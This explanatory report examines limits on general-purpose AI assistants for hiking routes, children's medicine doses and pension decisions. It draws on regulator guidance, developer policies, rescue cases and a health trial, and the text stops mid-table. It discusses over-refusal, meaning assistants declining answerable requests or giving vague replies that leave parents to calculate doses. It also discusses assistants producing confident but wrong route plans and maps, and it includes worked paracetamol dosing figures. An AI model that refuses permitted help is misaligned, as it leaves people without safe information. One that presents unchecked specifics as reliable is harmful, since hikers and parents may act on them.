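# Limits on general-purpose AI assistants in outdoor travel, health and finance

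## What a limit on an assistant is, and where information becomes advice

General-purpose assistants are chatbots built to answer questions on any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask them for help with essays and computer code, but also with decisions where a mistake can cause physical or financial harm, such as which way to walk down from a mountain hut, how much medicine to give a feverish child, or whether to give up a pension. No regulator has approved these products for such work. People disagree about whether and how developers or regulators should limit the answers. Part of the disagreement is over what "limits" means, since some people use the word for a short disclaimer and others for a law.

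A limit is any rule or design that keeps an assistant from giving some kind of answer or changes how it gives one. The definition is deliberately broad so that it covers small print, statutes, and the more interesting choices between them.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. Its developer, the company that trains it, also trains it on conversations so that it produces replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the model's input as a list of messages, each with a role. Some messages come from OpenAI. Others are standing instructions from a business that has built its own product on the model, such as a bank or a hiking website. (OpenAI calls this business the "developer"; this report calls it the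 "deploying business" to avoid confusion with the company that trains the model.) The user's question follows these messages, which the user may not know exist.

The model can also call a tool, such as a web browser. It writes a request, the tool's output goes into the conversation, and the model continues from there. Without a search, the answer depends on what the user has typed and what the model learned from training data that ends at some date.

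A navigation app searches a stored map for the quickest connection. The map may be out of date, but the app can only describe paths that are on it. An assistant writing without a map tool can describe a path that does not exist, because nothing in the way it composes text requires the path to be real.

A general-purpose assistant differs from a medical device in what its maker has promised. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker offers it for. An app sold for calculating children's doses can be tested on that task, but a company that sells an assistant for everything has named no particular task to test it on.

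A licensed adviser has to learn about the client before recommending anything, and a client who gets bad advice has recourse, meaning they can complain, seek compensation or go to court. People who use assistants for financial questions mostly lack this recourse. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote in March 2026 that people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about money are not receiving regulated advice and do not currently have the protection of the Financial Ombudsman or the national compensation scheme. Such conversations are outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The FCA added that a model a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice is probably inside it. The same model can therefore be inside or outside the perimeter, depending on who offers it and for what purpose.

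### The possible limits, from mildest to most severe

OpenAI distinguishes two ways in which an assistant that has understood its task can cause harm. It may follow a harmful instruction, or it may make a mistake in carrying out a harmless one. OpenAI's example of such a mistake is an incorrect medication dosage. Refusals are most familiar from the first kind of case, where the user wants something nobody should have. The hiker, the parent and the saver make harmless requests, and the risk is that the answer is wrong or that they misapply a correct one. This changes what a limit has to achieve. Refusing a would-be poisoner succeeds if the person goes without the answer, but refusing a parent succeeds only if what the parent does instead, such as calling a pharmacist, searching the web or guessing, is better than the answer would have been.

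At least nine limits are possible, and they would work roughly as follows for a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a child.

| Limit | What the parent receives | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The dose, with a standing statement that the assistant is not a doctor | Developer or deploying business; a regulator can require it |
| Warning | The dose, with the particular danger: this liquid comes in two strengths | Developer or deploying business; a regulator can require it |
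| Question back | "Which strength is on the bottle?", then the dose | Developer or deploying business |
| General answer only | How weight and strength determine a dose, with no figure for this child | Developer or deploying business; a regulator, by reserving personal advice to licence-holders |
| Partial answer | The gap to leave between doses and when to seek help, without the volume | Developer or deploying business |
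| Routing | A pharmacist, an official dosing page or the output of a specialist tool | Developer or deploying business; a regulator can require it |
| Refusal | A reply that declines to give a dose | Developer or deploying business; a court can order it |
| Removal of a feature | No health function for anyone, for example no reading of photographed medicine labels | Developer or deploying business; a regulator or court can order it |
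| Legal ban | No dose that the company may lawfully provide | A legislature, with regulators and courts to enforce it |

The table ranks limits by how much of the requested content they withhold, and from how many people. The order of adjacent limits can change with the circumstances. For example, referring a parent to a pharmacist who answers the phone at once gives them more than a general answer does, and asking the parent a question takes only a few seconds if they have the bottle in hand. OpenAI calls the partial answer a "safe completion". The typical error at the severe end of the table is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the assistant could have answered safely.

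Developers already combine several of these. By default, the *Model Spec* requires the assistant to inform users on legal, medical and financial matters without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and to add a short disclaimer. In one example, a user asks whether to buy shares in an invented company. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant declines to give direct advice, says that broad index funds serve most people better than single shares, and offers to set out the case for and against the company. In the reply OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant does little more than decline. In another example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The violation is a flat diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension", while the approved reply explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this, names common triggers and lists the signs that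 call for a doctor. OpenAI therefore counts both the bare refusal and the confident diagnosis as violations of the same rule. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

A business that deploys the assistant can override the rule by explicit instruction, but an ordinary user cannot. For example, a hospital could switch it off in a tool for its own doctors, while a patient who types "skip the caveats" should still get them under the rule as written.

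Developers also set limits by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A year earlier the wording was wider and covered any "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as one way for model makers to protect themselves from claims by moving liability to users. That seems right about what the terms can do. They bind the customer but do not change what the model writes when a parent asks about a dose. The newer wording does not apply to the parent, who is neither building nor offering a tool.

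New York legislators have considered something close to a ban. According to TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots*, a state senate committee unanimously passed bill S7263, which would let users sue a company whose chatbot gave what amounts to licensed legal or medical advice, even if it came with a disclaimer. General educational explanations would remain lawful, so even this proposal depends on someone being able to tell an explanation from advice.

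### Information, recommendation, instruction and action

An answer can be any of four things, and a limit that suits one may be pointless for another.

General information, such as "paracetamol lowers fever" or a table of share prices, describes the world without being applied to a particular person. The FCA's *Advice or information* (2019), guidance for financial firms, distinguishes information from advice by whether there is an element of opinion. Information consists of facts and figures, while advice in effect recommends a course of action. The FCA adds that selecting facts can turn them into advice. For example, reporting only the good news about a fund pushes the listener towards it, even if every statement is true.

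The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* defines a personal recommendation as advice that the adviser either presents as suitable for one person or bases on that person's circumstances. The adviser can imply suitability without using the word "suitable". For example, a firm does this when it shows several products and highlights one with "people like you tend to buy this product". Advice that a publisher issues exclusively to the public, such as a newspaper column, is not a personal recommendation.

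Step-by-step instructions can be general, like directions for drawing up liquid in an oral syringe, or they can imply a recommendation. "Transfer the pension as follows" presupposes that transferring is a good idea, so an assistant that gives those steps without offering an opinion is less neutral than it appears.

When an assistant acts for the user, it submits the transfer form or orders the medicine itself. OpenAI notes that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. In the other three cases, a person still has to read the answer before acting on it, and may notice that something is wrong. An action has no such check unless somebody builds one in, which is why OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review.

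Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes much the same divisions and shows where they leave gaps. Recommending a medicine or its dose is a "High-risk AI Recommendation", and so is a personalised recommendation to buy or sell specific investment products. A qualified person must review these recommendations before they reach an individual who might rely on them, and that individual must be told that AI was involved. Explaining how a treatment or investment works is exempt if the explanation isn't applied to the individual. The policy has separate requirements for physical actions, where hardware acts on the model's output without human approval.

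Two of the three cases fit this scheme badly. Walking routes are not on the list of high-risk areas, which includes navigation only where the model steers a vehicle, drone or robot. Whether a final-salary pension counts as an "investment product" is arguable, because it is a scheme's promise of income and nobody bought it in a market. The review requirement is easiest to picture when a clinic or an adviser stands between Claude and the patient or client. It is much less clear how review should work when the person who asks is also the one who will rely on the answer.

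### Precision and accuracy

Precise guidance is an answer specific enough to act on directly, such as a route, a dose, or a named product and amount. Such an answer can be specific (it names a figure or a path), personal (it fits this child or this saver) and directly usable (it includes everything the person needs to act). Critics of assistants often object to "precise" answers without distinguishing these properties.

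An answer can be specific without being usable. A dose of "7.5 ml", for example, doesn't tell a parent how much medicine the child will get unless the strength of the liquid is also given. Healthify's *Paracetamol dosing chart and timing*, a New Zealand card for parents, has blank lines for the strength, the child's weight and the dose in millilitres. A reply that gives only the dose in millilitres may look complete, but it leaves out the strength and the weight.

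An answer is accurate if it is true, regardless of how precise it is. "The descent takes two hours and ten minutes by the east path" is precise, but it is false if the bridge on that path has washed away. "Children's doses depend on weight" is accurate but imprecise. Much of the unease about precise answers arises because readers take precision as a sign of accuracy, and a language model can give a figure to two decimal places whether or not the figure has any basis.

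### Three questions, reworded

A walker who wants to get down to a valley might ask a general question, such as "What are the usual ways down from this hut, and how long do they take?" Guidebooks contain the answer, and a model that has learned from them may well have it. If the walker asks for the fastest way down today, the question is still not personal, but answering it requires different facts, such as last night's rain, a closed path or snow in a gully. The question becomes personal if the walker adds that it is two o'clock, that a ten-year-old is with them and that one of them has a bad knee. The answer then also depends on the pace of the slowest member and the hours of daylight left. For this question, the distinction between lasting and current facts matters more than the one between general and personal questions, and definitions borrowed from finance or medicine do not capture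 that.

The second question is about paracetamol. In general form: "How do doctors work out a child's dose?" The answer from bpacnz, a New Zealand publisher of prescribing guidance, is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every four to six hours, up to 60 mg per kilogram a day. The personal version is "How much for my child, who weighs 14 kg?", and the step from one to the other is a multiplication:

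- 14 × 15 mg = 210 mg per dose, and 14 × 60 mg = 840 mg as the most in a day, which is four such doses.
- The common infant liquid has 120 mg in 5 ml, or 24 mg per ml, so 210 mg is 8.75 ml.
- The stronger liquid has 250 mg in 5 ml, or 50 mg per ml, so 210 mg is 4.2 ml.

It is hard to say where in that calculation information became advice. Anthropic exempts cases where the model applies a fixed formula and exercises no judgment about the individual, but it lists recommending a dose as high-risk, and this calculation fits both descriptions.

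Official sources also give different doses. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* sets doses mainly by age, with 7.5 ml of the infant liquid (180 mg) at two to three years and 10 ml (240 mg) at four to five. A 14 kg child could be three or four, so the official dose is 180, 210 or 240 mg, depending on the country and the child's age. Four British doses for a four-year-old of that weight (960 mg) exceed the New Zealand daily maximum. Any one of these figures is a specific and defensible answer from an assistant, but the answer is harder to check if the assistant mixes the two systems or does not say which it used.

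Advice can also be bad when the dose is correct. If the parent has mentioned that the child is limp and hard to wake, a reply that calculates the dose correctly but suggests bed rest is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs.

In the third question, a 58-year-old considers exchanging a final-salary pension, which pays an income for life based on salary and years of service, for a pot of money to draw on freely. "What does a person lose by making this exchange?" is a request for information. "Is it usually a good idea?" is a request for a general opinion, and British guidance treats such generic advice more lightly. The FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment* gives the example of advice on the merits of investing in Japan rather than Europe. "I am 58. Should I give up mine?" is a request for a personal recommendation. The FCA's glossary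 entry *personal recommendation* applies the same two tests, suitability and circumstances, to advice on pension transfers.

A calculation cannot answer whether someone should transfer a pension. Under the FCA's *COBS 19 Pensions supplementary provisions*, a specialist in pension transfers must give or check the advice. The firm should start by assuming that a transfer will be unsuitable, unless there is clear evidence that it is in the client's best interests. It has to weigh the client's realistic income needs, their wish for certainty of income, the chance that they would spend the pot in an unplanned way, and whether they could reach the same goal by other means. Age is only one of many relevant facts, and it is the only one the typed question includes. According to Actuarial Post's *FCA issue their conditions on advising on pension transfers*, savers need not take advice if their benefits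 are worth £30,000 or less. A firm that does advise them must still follow the FCA's rules.

Human advisers already give a version of the partial answer. In what the FCA calls abridged advice, a firm may advise a client against a pension transfer or say that it cannot take a view without the full analysis, but it may not recommend a transfer. The rule allows the short answer to err only towards staying because a mistaken transfer is costly and often irreversible.

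### Advice by small steps

A question's place on the scale is less clear in a conversation than in the rewordings above, because a conversation can move toward advice in small steps. Suppose the 58-year-old asks what a final-salary pension is, then what happens to it if the employer fails. The user next mentions a £40,000 mortgage and asks how lump sums work, then what people in this position usually consider. By the sixth message the user writes, "So the certain income matters less for me, then?" and the assistant agrees that, given the mortgage, flexibility has real value. Each reply goes only slightly further than the one before, and the assistant never writes "you should transfer", but the user still comes away with a recommendation to do so.

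Financial regulators dealt with this problem before chatbots raised it. The FCA's *PERG 8.30A Pre-purchase questioning (including decision trees)* covers websites that ask a customer a series of questions and narrow the options as they go. For personal recommendations, the FCA looks at the whole exchange. If a firm has gathered facts about a customer, in one interview or over a long relationship, and the customer could reasonably expect it to use them, then any recommendation counts as based on those facts. A disclaimer is unlikely to help at that point. The FCA wrote this for investment firms, so it applies to general-purpose assistants only by analogy, but the analogy is close. It also shows a practical weakness in limits that check one message at a time, because no single message in the pension conversation would trigger them. An inspector can read every branch of a decision tree but can't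 do the same for a chat, because nobody writes out its branches beforehand.

OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. Someone who mentioned a serious illness at the start may believe that the final answer takes it into account. Under the FCA's approach, a recommendation that a firm presents as based on the client's circumstances is a personal one even if the firm ignored them. This approach focuses on what the client was led to expect, which is probably also the source of the harm.

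Judging the whole conversation also has a drawback. The FCA says that if an investor asks for a recommendation, any response is likely to count as advice. If that were applied strictly to an assistant that had been told about the user's mortgage, almost anything it could then say about pensions would count as advice.

### When the vague answer is the dangerous one

Making an assistant's answers less exact can make them less safe, as the paracetamol question shows. Suppose a limit reduces the reply to "about 7.5 ml of children's paracetamol". With the infant liquid, that is the NHS dose of 180 mg for a child of two or three. But if the bottle belongs to an older sibling and holds the stronger liquid, which the NHS lists for children of six and over, 7.5 ml contains 375 mg, or nearly 27 mg per kilogram for a child of 14 kg. Four of those doses in a day make 1,500 mg, while the New Zealand maximum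 for that child is 840 mg. The longer reply, "180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of the liquid marked 120 mg in 5 ml; check the label, because a stronger one exists", is both more precise and plainly safer.

If a limit stops an assistant from giving a child's paracetamol dose, the parent has to calculate it. In guidance from 2007, bpacnz observed that if clinicians find these doses difficult to calculate, parents will often find it much harder. Mistakes with paracetamol can be fatal. The review article *Paracetamol use in infants and young children* cites an analysis of 200 reports, from an international database, of suspected fatal reactions to paracetamol in children under five; 30% of them involved medication errors such as an accidental overdose by a parent or a health worker. These reports are a selected sample, and the figure does not show how many errors began with a vague instruction, but it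 makes it hard to assume that leaving the calculation to parents is harmless.

However, vagueness is the greater danger only when the parent will give the medicine anyway, the exact answer would have been right, and the assistant has the facts it needs. If the parent has guessed the child's weight, an exact dose is only as reliable as that guess but looks more certain. A reply that gives no dose but refers the parent to the age table on the label may be as safe as the full calculation, since the packet is usually within reach.

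For the walker's question, by contrast, the less definite reply is better. An exact route adds no safety when nobody has checked the path since the rain, so it is better to say "the east path is usually quicker, but ask the warden about the bridge". For the pension, a balanced "it depends on your circumstances" is less protective than the presumption against transferring that a regulated adviser must start from, even though it sounds cautious.

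## Outdoor travel: route advice without current local knowledge

Since April 2025, rescuers or news reports in Canada, Poland and the United States have linked at least four mountain rescues to plans that hikers made with an AI assistant. All the hikers survived. For two of the rescues, published accounts disagree about what the assistant did or which assistant it was.

### Four rescues

The earliest took place on Unnecessary Mountain, north of Vancouver, on Sunday 20 April 2025. Two hikers became unsteady on snow on the way down, and volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue helped them off. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* reports that the pair had used ChatGPT and Google Maps and had set out in flat-soled sneakers, so the rescuers asked for their boot sizes and carried up boots and ski poles. In Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT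 after rescue* (2025), the team commented that the two tools are "not always best for backcountry navigation". Neither account gives ChatGPT's answer, so it may have left out the snow, or the hikers may have ignored a warning. Maria Masiar, a search manager on the same team, told the Canadian magazine The Narwhal about a group who wanted to write a song about climbing a mountain, asked an AI for suggestions and got Unnecessary Mountain. If that was the same rescue, which is possible, the hikers got the idea for the mountain from an AI as well as help with the plan.

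In early July 2026, two hikers in the Polish Tatras wanted a shorter way to the Valley of the Five Ponds, and an AI suggested a traverse called Świnicka Ławka. WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026) describes it as a narrow ledge about two-thirds of the way up a 350-metre north face, reasonably safe only for experienced climbers with proper equipment. The hikers got stuck below a peak called Niebieska Turnia, and a helicopter rescued them. An Australian magazine item, Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026), calls them Polish and names the tool as ChatGPT. *Du lietuviai evakuoti iš Lenkijos Tatrų* (2026), from Lithuania's public broadcaster LRT, confirms that they were Lithuanian. It remains unclear whether the tool was ChatGPT, because the rescuers' statement, quoted in Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026), mentions only "artificial intelligence".

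Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, camped at 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta on Saturday 29 August 2026 and left for the summit at three the next morning. They expected the ascent to take eight hours, but it took about sixteen. The local rule is to turn round at noon, wherever you are, to leave daylight for the descent. They carried on, came down in the dark and strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, and one of them injured his knee in a fall. Rangers reached them on Monday morning. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) cites the sheriff's office as saying that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and the packing list. The office called this a "critical misstep" because Gemini recommended far too little food and water.

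The complaint about food is weaker than it sounds, because a food list written for eight hours will leave any party short if they spend the night in a canyon. The sheriff's office adds that the shortage mattered especially once the eight-hour ascent had become a much longer ordeal. It would be more useful to know where the eight-hour estimate came from and whether Gemini mentioned the noon rule, but the sheriff's statement covers neither.

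The Crown Mountain rescue, also near Vancouver, happened on the first weekend of October 2026. An early account, *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026), reported that a 16-year-old asked Claude for a route from the top of a gondola to Crown Mountain. The route led him off course to the foot of the Widowmaker Arete, a rock climb ten rope-lengths high. The helicopter could not get close to the wall. *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that two rescuers lowered themselves to the ground, built an anchor and moved him to a place where the helicopter could pick him up.

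Two days after his first article, Haro (2026) relayed the hiker's own account in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*. The hiker said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to work out what to pack, and had turned by accident onto an unmarked route. According to a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), he had climbed Crown before, used Claude to help plan a new way up, and mistook the arete for Crown Couloir, the gully he meant to climb. Only Haro's first article describes Claude leading him to the cliff, which the hiker denies. This case is therefore hard to count as a clear example of bad route advice from an assistant, although it is probably the most widely reported of the four.

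### What Google Maps had already done

Hikers were following bad directions on their phones well before they could ask a chatbot. Google Maps used to show a nonexistent trail from the Kennedy Falls area to the top of Mount Fromme, another mountain near Vancouver. On 4 November 2023 a man got stuck on a steep cliffside there, and The Star's *Hiker follows Google Maps to steep cliffside and gets stranded in Canada* (2023) reports that his rescuers believed he had followed the trail shown in the app. *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail* reports that he was the second hiker in two months to need rescue after following it. (Another hiker had died in the area in 2021, but there is no evidence that Google Maps played a part.) The rescuers complained that Google had not answered their requests to remove the trail. It disappeared from the app soon afterwards.

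This kind of error is easier to fix than a chatbot's. The ghost trail was a single false line in a database, so every user saw the same line, rescuers could point to it, and Google could delete it. An assistant without a map tool writes a new answer each time, so the next person who asks for a shortcut to the Five Ponds may get the ledge, a sensible path or something else. The developer can retrain the model or connect it to a map service, but rescuers have no simple way to check that the assistant no longer gives the dangerous answer.

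Problems with Google Maps continued after the line was deleted. John Blown of North Shore Rescue told The Narwhal that the number of calls related to the app has stayed fairly steady, even though no invented trails remain in his area. In July 2026, Lions Bay volunteers helped hikers who had used the app to plan a route along 18 kilometres of the Howe Sound Crest Trail. The route has more than 1,300 metres of climbing, with loose rock and scrambling. Google Maps estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes, but hikers usually need 8 to 14 hours and often spread the trip over two or three days. Google replied that its walking navigation is meant for streets, that it bases times on standard walking speeds, and that hikers should use maps and apps made for hiking. The app will still usually give a time for a mountain route if a user asks for one. Courts had also dealt with faulty charts and walking directions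 before chatbots existed.

### Why a plausible plan fails

The usual explanation is that an assistant does not know today's conditions. Stephen Hui, author of a guidebook to hikes around Vancouver, tried ChatGPT around the time of the Unnecessary Mountain rescue. Landymore reports that he found the directions "decent" for popular trails and poor for obscure ones, and thought its greatest weakness was a lack of relevant real-time information. Brent Calkin, who leads the Lions Bay team, also tried it and found that the quality of its answers depended heavily on how well he phrased the question. These are two people's unscored impressions of a 2025 product, and models have improved a great deal since.

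A more recent trial complicates the explanation. For WP Turystyka's *Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (2026), a Polish journalist asked Gemini in November 2026 to plan a day's walk in the Slovak Tatras. The plan covered 14 to 15 kilometres in five to six hours, with stops at a lake and a mountain hut, a suggestion for lunch and a packing list. It correctly allowed for the seasonal closure of some trails and a maintenance break on the cable cars, but its walking times suited summer. The journalist, who knows the area in every season, thought the walk would take almost eight hours on icy trails, not counting stops. Gemini proposed starting at eight in the morning, less than eight hours before sunset.

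Gemini had up-to-date information about closures but still produced a dangerous schedule. The journalist found a bulletin from the Slovak mountain rescue service that rated conditions as bad, with snow and ice on the trails and very strong wind higher up. Either Gemini never checked the bulletin, or it did and did not adjust the pace for those conditions. One trial cannot show how often assistants make this mistake.

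The four rescues are no better evidence for the idea that live data is the main thing missing:

| Case | What the hikers needed to know | How often that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary Mountain | Snow still covers the upper trail in April | With the season |
| Świnicka Ławka | The ledge is for equipped climbers | Practically never |
| Mount Shasta | Turn round at noon, even if the summit looks close | Practically never |
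| Crown Mountain | Where the way to the couloir leaves the way to the arete | Rarely |
| Gemini's plan for the Slovak Tatras | Ice and short days make summer times useless | With the season; the exact state of the ice, daily |

As far as the accounts show, none of the four rescues depended on a fact that had changed that week. Hui told the Vancouver Sun that hikers can reach British Columbia's mountain tops only from July to October, so anyone who knows the date and the mountain's height should expect snow in April. The hikers lacked the sort of information that guidebooks print every year, applied to the day and the people hiking. A live feed of snow and closures would still be valuable, since bridges wash away and winds pick up, but it is not clear that it would have kept these hikers out of trouble.

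The Świnicka Ławka case may show what goes wrong when a route comes from text instead of terrain data. The ledge is real and climbers have a name for it, but in writing, a climbers' traverse can look much like a walkers' path because both are named ways past a mountain. A navigation app whose map grades the ledge as climbing ground can exclude it from every route it suggests. A model working from text has to identify the grade and rule the route out, even though the user has asked for something shorter. This explanation is an inference, since the rescuers' statement does not identify the assistant or specify whether it had a map tool.

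AI-generated maps have cruder errors than written route advice. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger on Mount Shasta, met a man carrying a map he had printed from ChatGPT. *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Meyers found it "not even close to accurate", with invented route lines and wrong place names. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) adds that prominent features appeared on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. A program that draws a picture of a map need not tie its labels to coordinates, so the result can have contour lines, a legend and a red route and still be useless for finding north. A hiker can check a written description against a real map, but a generated map takes the place of the real map that would have exposed its errors.

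Assistants also know little about the walker. Calkin suggests asking people with local experience, who might warn you about a coming storm or tell you that you would be mad to take your six-year-old up that trail. The second warning depends on knowing about the child, which an assistant does only if the user mentions the child or the assistant asks. A hiker who doesn't know that footwear matters in April will not mention sneakers, so the assistant should ask. "What month are you going, who is with you, and have you walked on snow before?" would have been relevant in most of these cases. It would not have helped at Crown Mountain if the teenager's account is right, because he had planned a reasonable route and then lost it.

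### Four rescues and no denominator

Four rescues and some anecdotes from rangers show that hikers sometimes act on bad plans an assistant helped make. These cases are not enough to tell whether assistants make hiking more dangerous, because nobody knows how many people used one and came home safely.

The best figure on AI use comes from Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. Its superintendent, Chip Jenkins, told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% over the past year. "Travel information" includes hotels and opening hours as well as mountain routes, so the figure doesn't measure how many visitors used AI for route advice. The earlier figure of zero is also odd, given how many people were already using ChatGPT in 2025, and it might partly reflect a change in how the park asked.

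The figure still allows a rough calculation. Suppose that 26% of parties on Mount Shasta also use AI, and that it has no effect on their safety. AI users would then make up about a quarter of the people who need rescuing. Shasta averages a dozen rescues a year, so about three a year would involve parties that used a chatbot in their planning. Rangers have publicised one, the August rescue. One such rescue, or even three, is about what coincidence would produce. This doesn't mean that AI protects people, and the comparison is uncertain because Grand Teton's visitors may be quite unlike Shasta's climbers and rangers may not ask everyone they help about AI use.

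To find out whether AI assistants make hiking more dangerous, rescue teams would have to ask every party they rescue how it planned the trip, including those that don't volunteer it. Someone would also have to ask hikers who got down the same trails safely. If assistants add to the danger, their use should be more common among the rescued hikers, after adjusting for the likelihood that beginners use assistants more.

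Total callouts are easier to count, and they show no clear effect so far. Meyers expects 2026 to be an average year on Shasta. Wyoming had recorded 312 search and rescue calls in 2026 when Peterson wrote in late October, against 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. She describes calls as having gone down, but that compares ten months with twelve. At the same daily rate, 2026 would end with about 386 calls, well below 2025 and slightly above 2024, though this is a rough estimate because calls probably don't arrive evenly through the year. In Lions Bay, Masiar's team usually gets four or five calls in July but had ten in July 2026. She listed dehydration and falls as causes and also mentioned wasps, and at least one of that month's parties had planned with Google Maps. None of these totals can isolate the effect of AI, because weather and visitor numbers also affect them.

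The famous rescues happened alongside more ordinary ones. Polish rescuers helped 55 people in the first week of July 2026, among them a scientist who had broken a leg after leaving a cave and a tourist stuck at night among fallen trees. The two Lithuanians were the unusual case. Two days before the Unnecessary Mountain rescue, the Lions Bay team had gone to Brunswick Mountain, where hikers without mountaineering gear were stuck on steep snow near the summit. One of them had a dead phone and had wandered down a remote creek. Squamish Reporter mentions no chatbot in that story. The hikers had made much the same mistake as those on Unnecessary Mountain, in similar snow, and their evening was more dangerous. According to BCSARA, the province's search and rescue association, the three main reasons for callouts in British Columbia are injury, getting lost and exceeding one's abilities. All four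 AI cases fit that list.

The reporting is likely to be skewed in both directions. A rescue is more newsworthy when a chatbot was involved, as with the teenager on Crown Mountain. But some hikers will be too embarrassed to mention the chatbot, and some bad plans end in a miserable walk out in the dark without a call for help. Reports also miss trips that people called off because an assistant advised against them.

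### Avoid it, or treat it as the latest tool

Many rescuers nevertheless tell people to avoid assistants for route advice, or at least not to depend on them. Paul Markey, who managed the Crown Mountain search, told CTV News that Claude "has never been in the outdoors" and urged people to do their own research. The Siskiyou County sheriff's office gave milder advice after the Shasta rescue, telling people never to rely solely on AI and to call the ranger station first.

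Markey's argument that an AI has never been outdoors is incomplete, because the same is true of a paper map. A good map or guidebook gives a hiker the work of someone who surveyed or walked the ground and put their name to the result. Hui rightly complained that it is hard to tell whether an answer from ChatGPT comes from a reliable source or an outdated, obscure one. This is less of a problem when the answer links to the bulletin or guide it used and the hiker opens the link.

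Other rescue veterans see assistants as the latest of many things that have led people into trouble outdoors. Peterson traces the problem back through Instagram, which began drawing people to photogenic and sometimes deadly places about a decade ago, to Google Maps and reliance on a phone signal. Jim Moss, a recreation lawyer and rescue volunteer in Colorado, points out that more people are outdoors because the media have been encouraging them to go for twenty years. Masiar complains at least as much about Instagram as about AI. She says Instagram has turned Tunnel Bluffs, a lookout that was once almost unknown, into her team's most common location for twisted ankles. Mountain Rescue England and Wales has blamed social media and poor navigation apps for a record rise in callouts.

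The historical point is correct, and the rescue figures don't contradict it. But a photograph of a summit leaves all the planning to the viewer, while Gemini's Tatra plan included distances, huts, lunch and a departure time. A visitor who had never seen the Tatras in November would reasonably think the planning was finished. Meyers said much the same about the three men on Shasta. He gave them credit for trying, since plenty of visitors do no research, but thought they had "kind of turned their brains off". The Narwhal cites a study by French and Italian researchers in which access to AI almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. Participants became more confident in their answers even though the researchers had deliberately made the AI's information wrong. The study was not about hiking, but it is evidence for the effect Meyers thought he saw.

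Whether a hiker would be safer without the assistant depends on what they would do instead. Masiar recommends a trip-planning service, guides, local hiking groups and AllTrails, although AllTrails worried many rescue teams when it let users customise routes with AI. A hiker who follows that advice will probably do better than one who only asks a chatbot, but one who relies on Google Maps may get an estimate of 5 hours and 13 minutes for a two-day trail. The best alternative for the three men on Shasta was to call the ranger station, and Gemini could have suggested that at the top of its packing list.

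## Health: the gap between what a model knows and what its users decide

Researchers know much more about assistants' health advice than about their route advice. They have run a randomised trial comparing members of the public with and without chatbots, which nobody seems to have tried with hikers, and they have graded replies to many medical questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million.

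Models pass medical exams, and doctors often prefer their answers to those written by other doctors. Yet in the trial, people who used a chatbot chose no better than people who searched the web. These findings can all be true because the exams and doctors' ratings measure the quality of a model's answers, while the trial measured what people decided after using one.

### Exam scores, replies and decisions

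Suppose a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. An exam question about this case would give the student's age, how the pain began and every other relevant sign, then offer a few diagnoses to choose from. A model's exam score is the share of such questions it answers correctly.

Researchers measure the quality of a reply by giving the model a message a patient might type and having doctors, or another model, grade the response. Measuring a decision requires having a person use the assistant and recording what they then choose to do, such as lying down in a dark room or going to hospital.

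A model that would pick the right diagnosis from a list may still write a reply that doesn't mention how urgent the problem is. Even a good reply may not help a user who doesn't believe it, or who left out an important detail, such as that the pain was sudden. The most important measurement would be the patient's health afterwards, but none of the tests of consumer advice described below followed patients that far.

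### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

The main evidence on users' decisions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which reports an online trial run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including the one about the student at the cinema. All three agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

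The 1,298 participants were British adults, in groups that roughly matched the national population. Each worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms had started at home. The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+. GPT-4o was the OpenAI model that the public was most likely to use at the time, and Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

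| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
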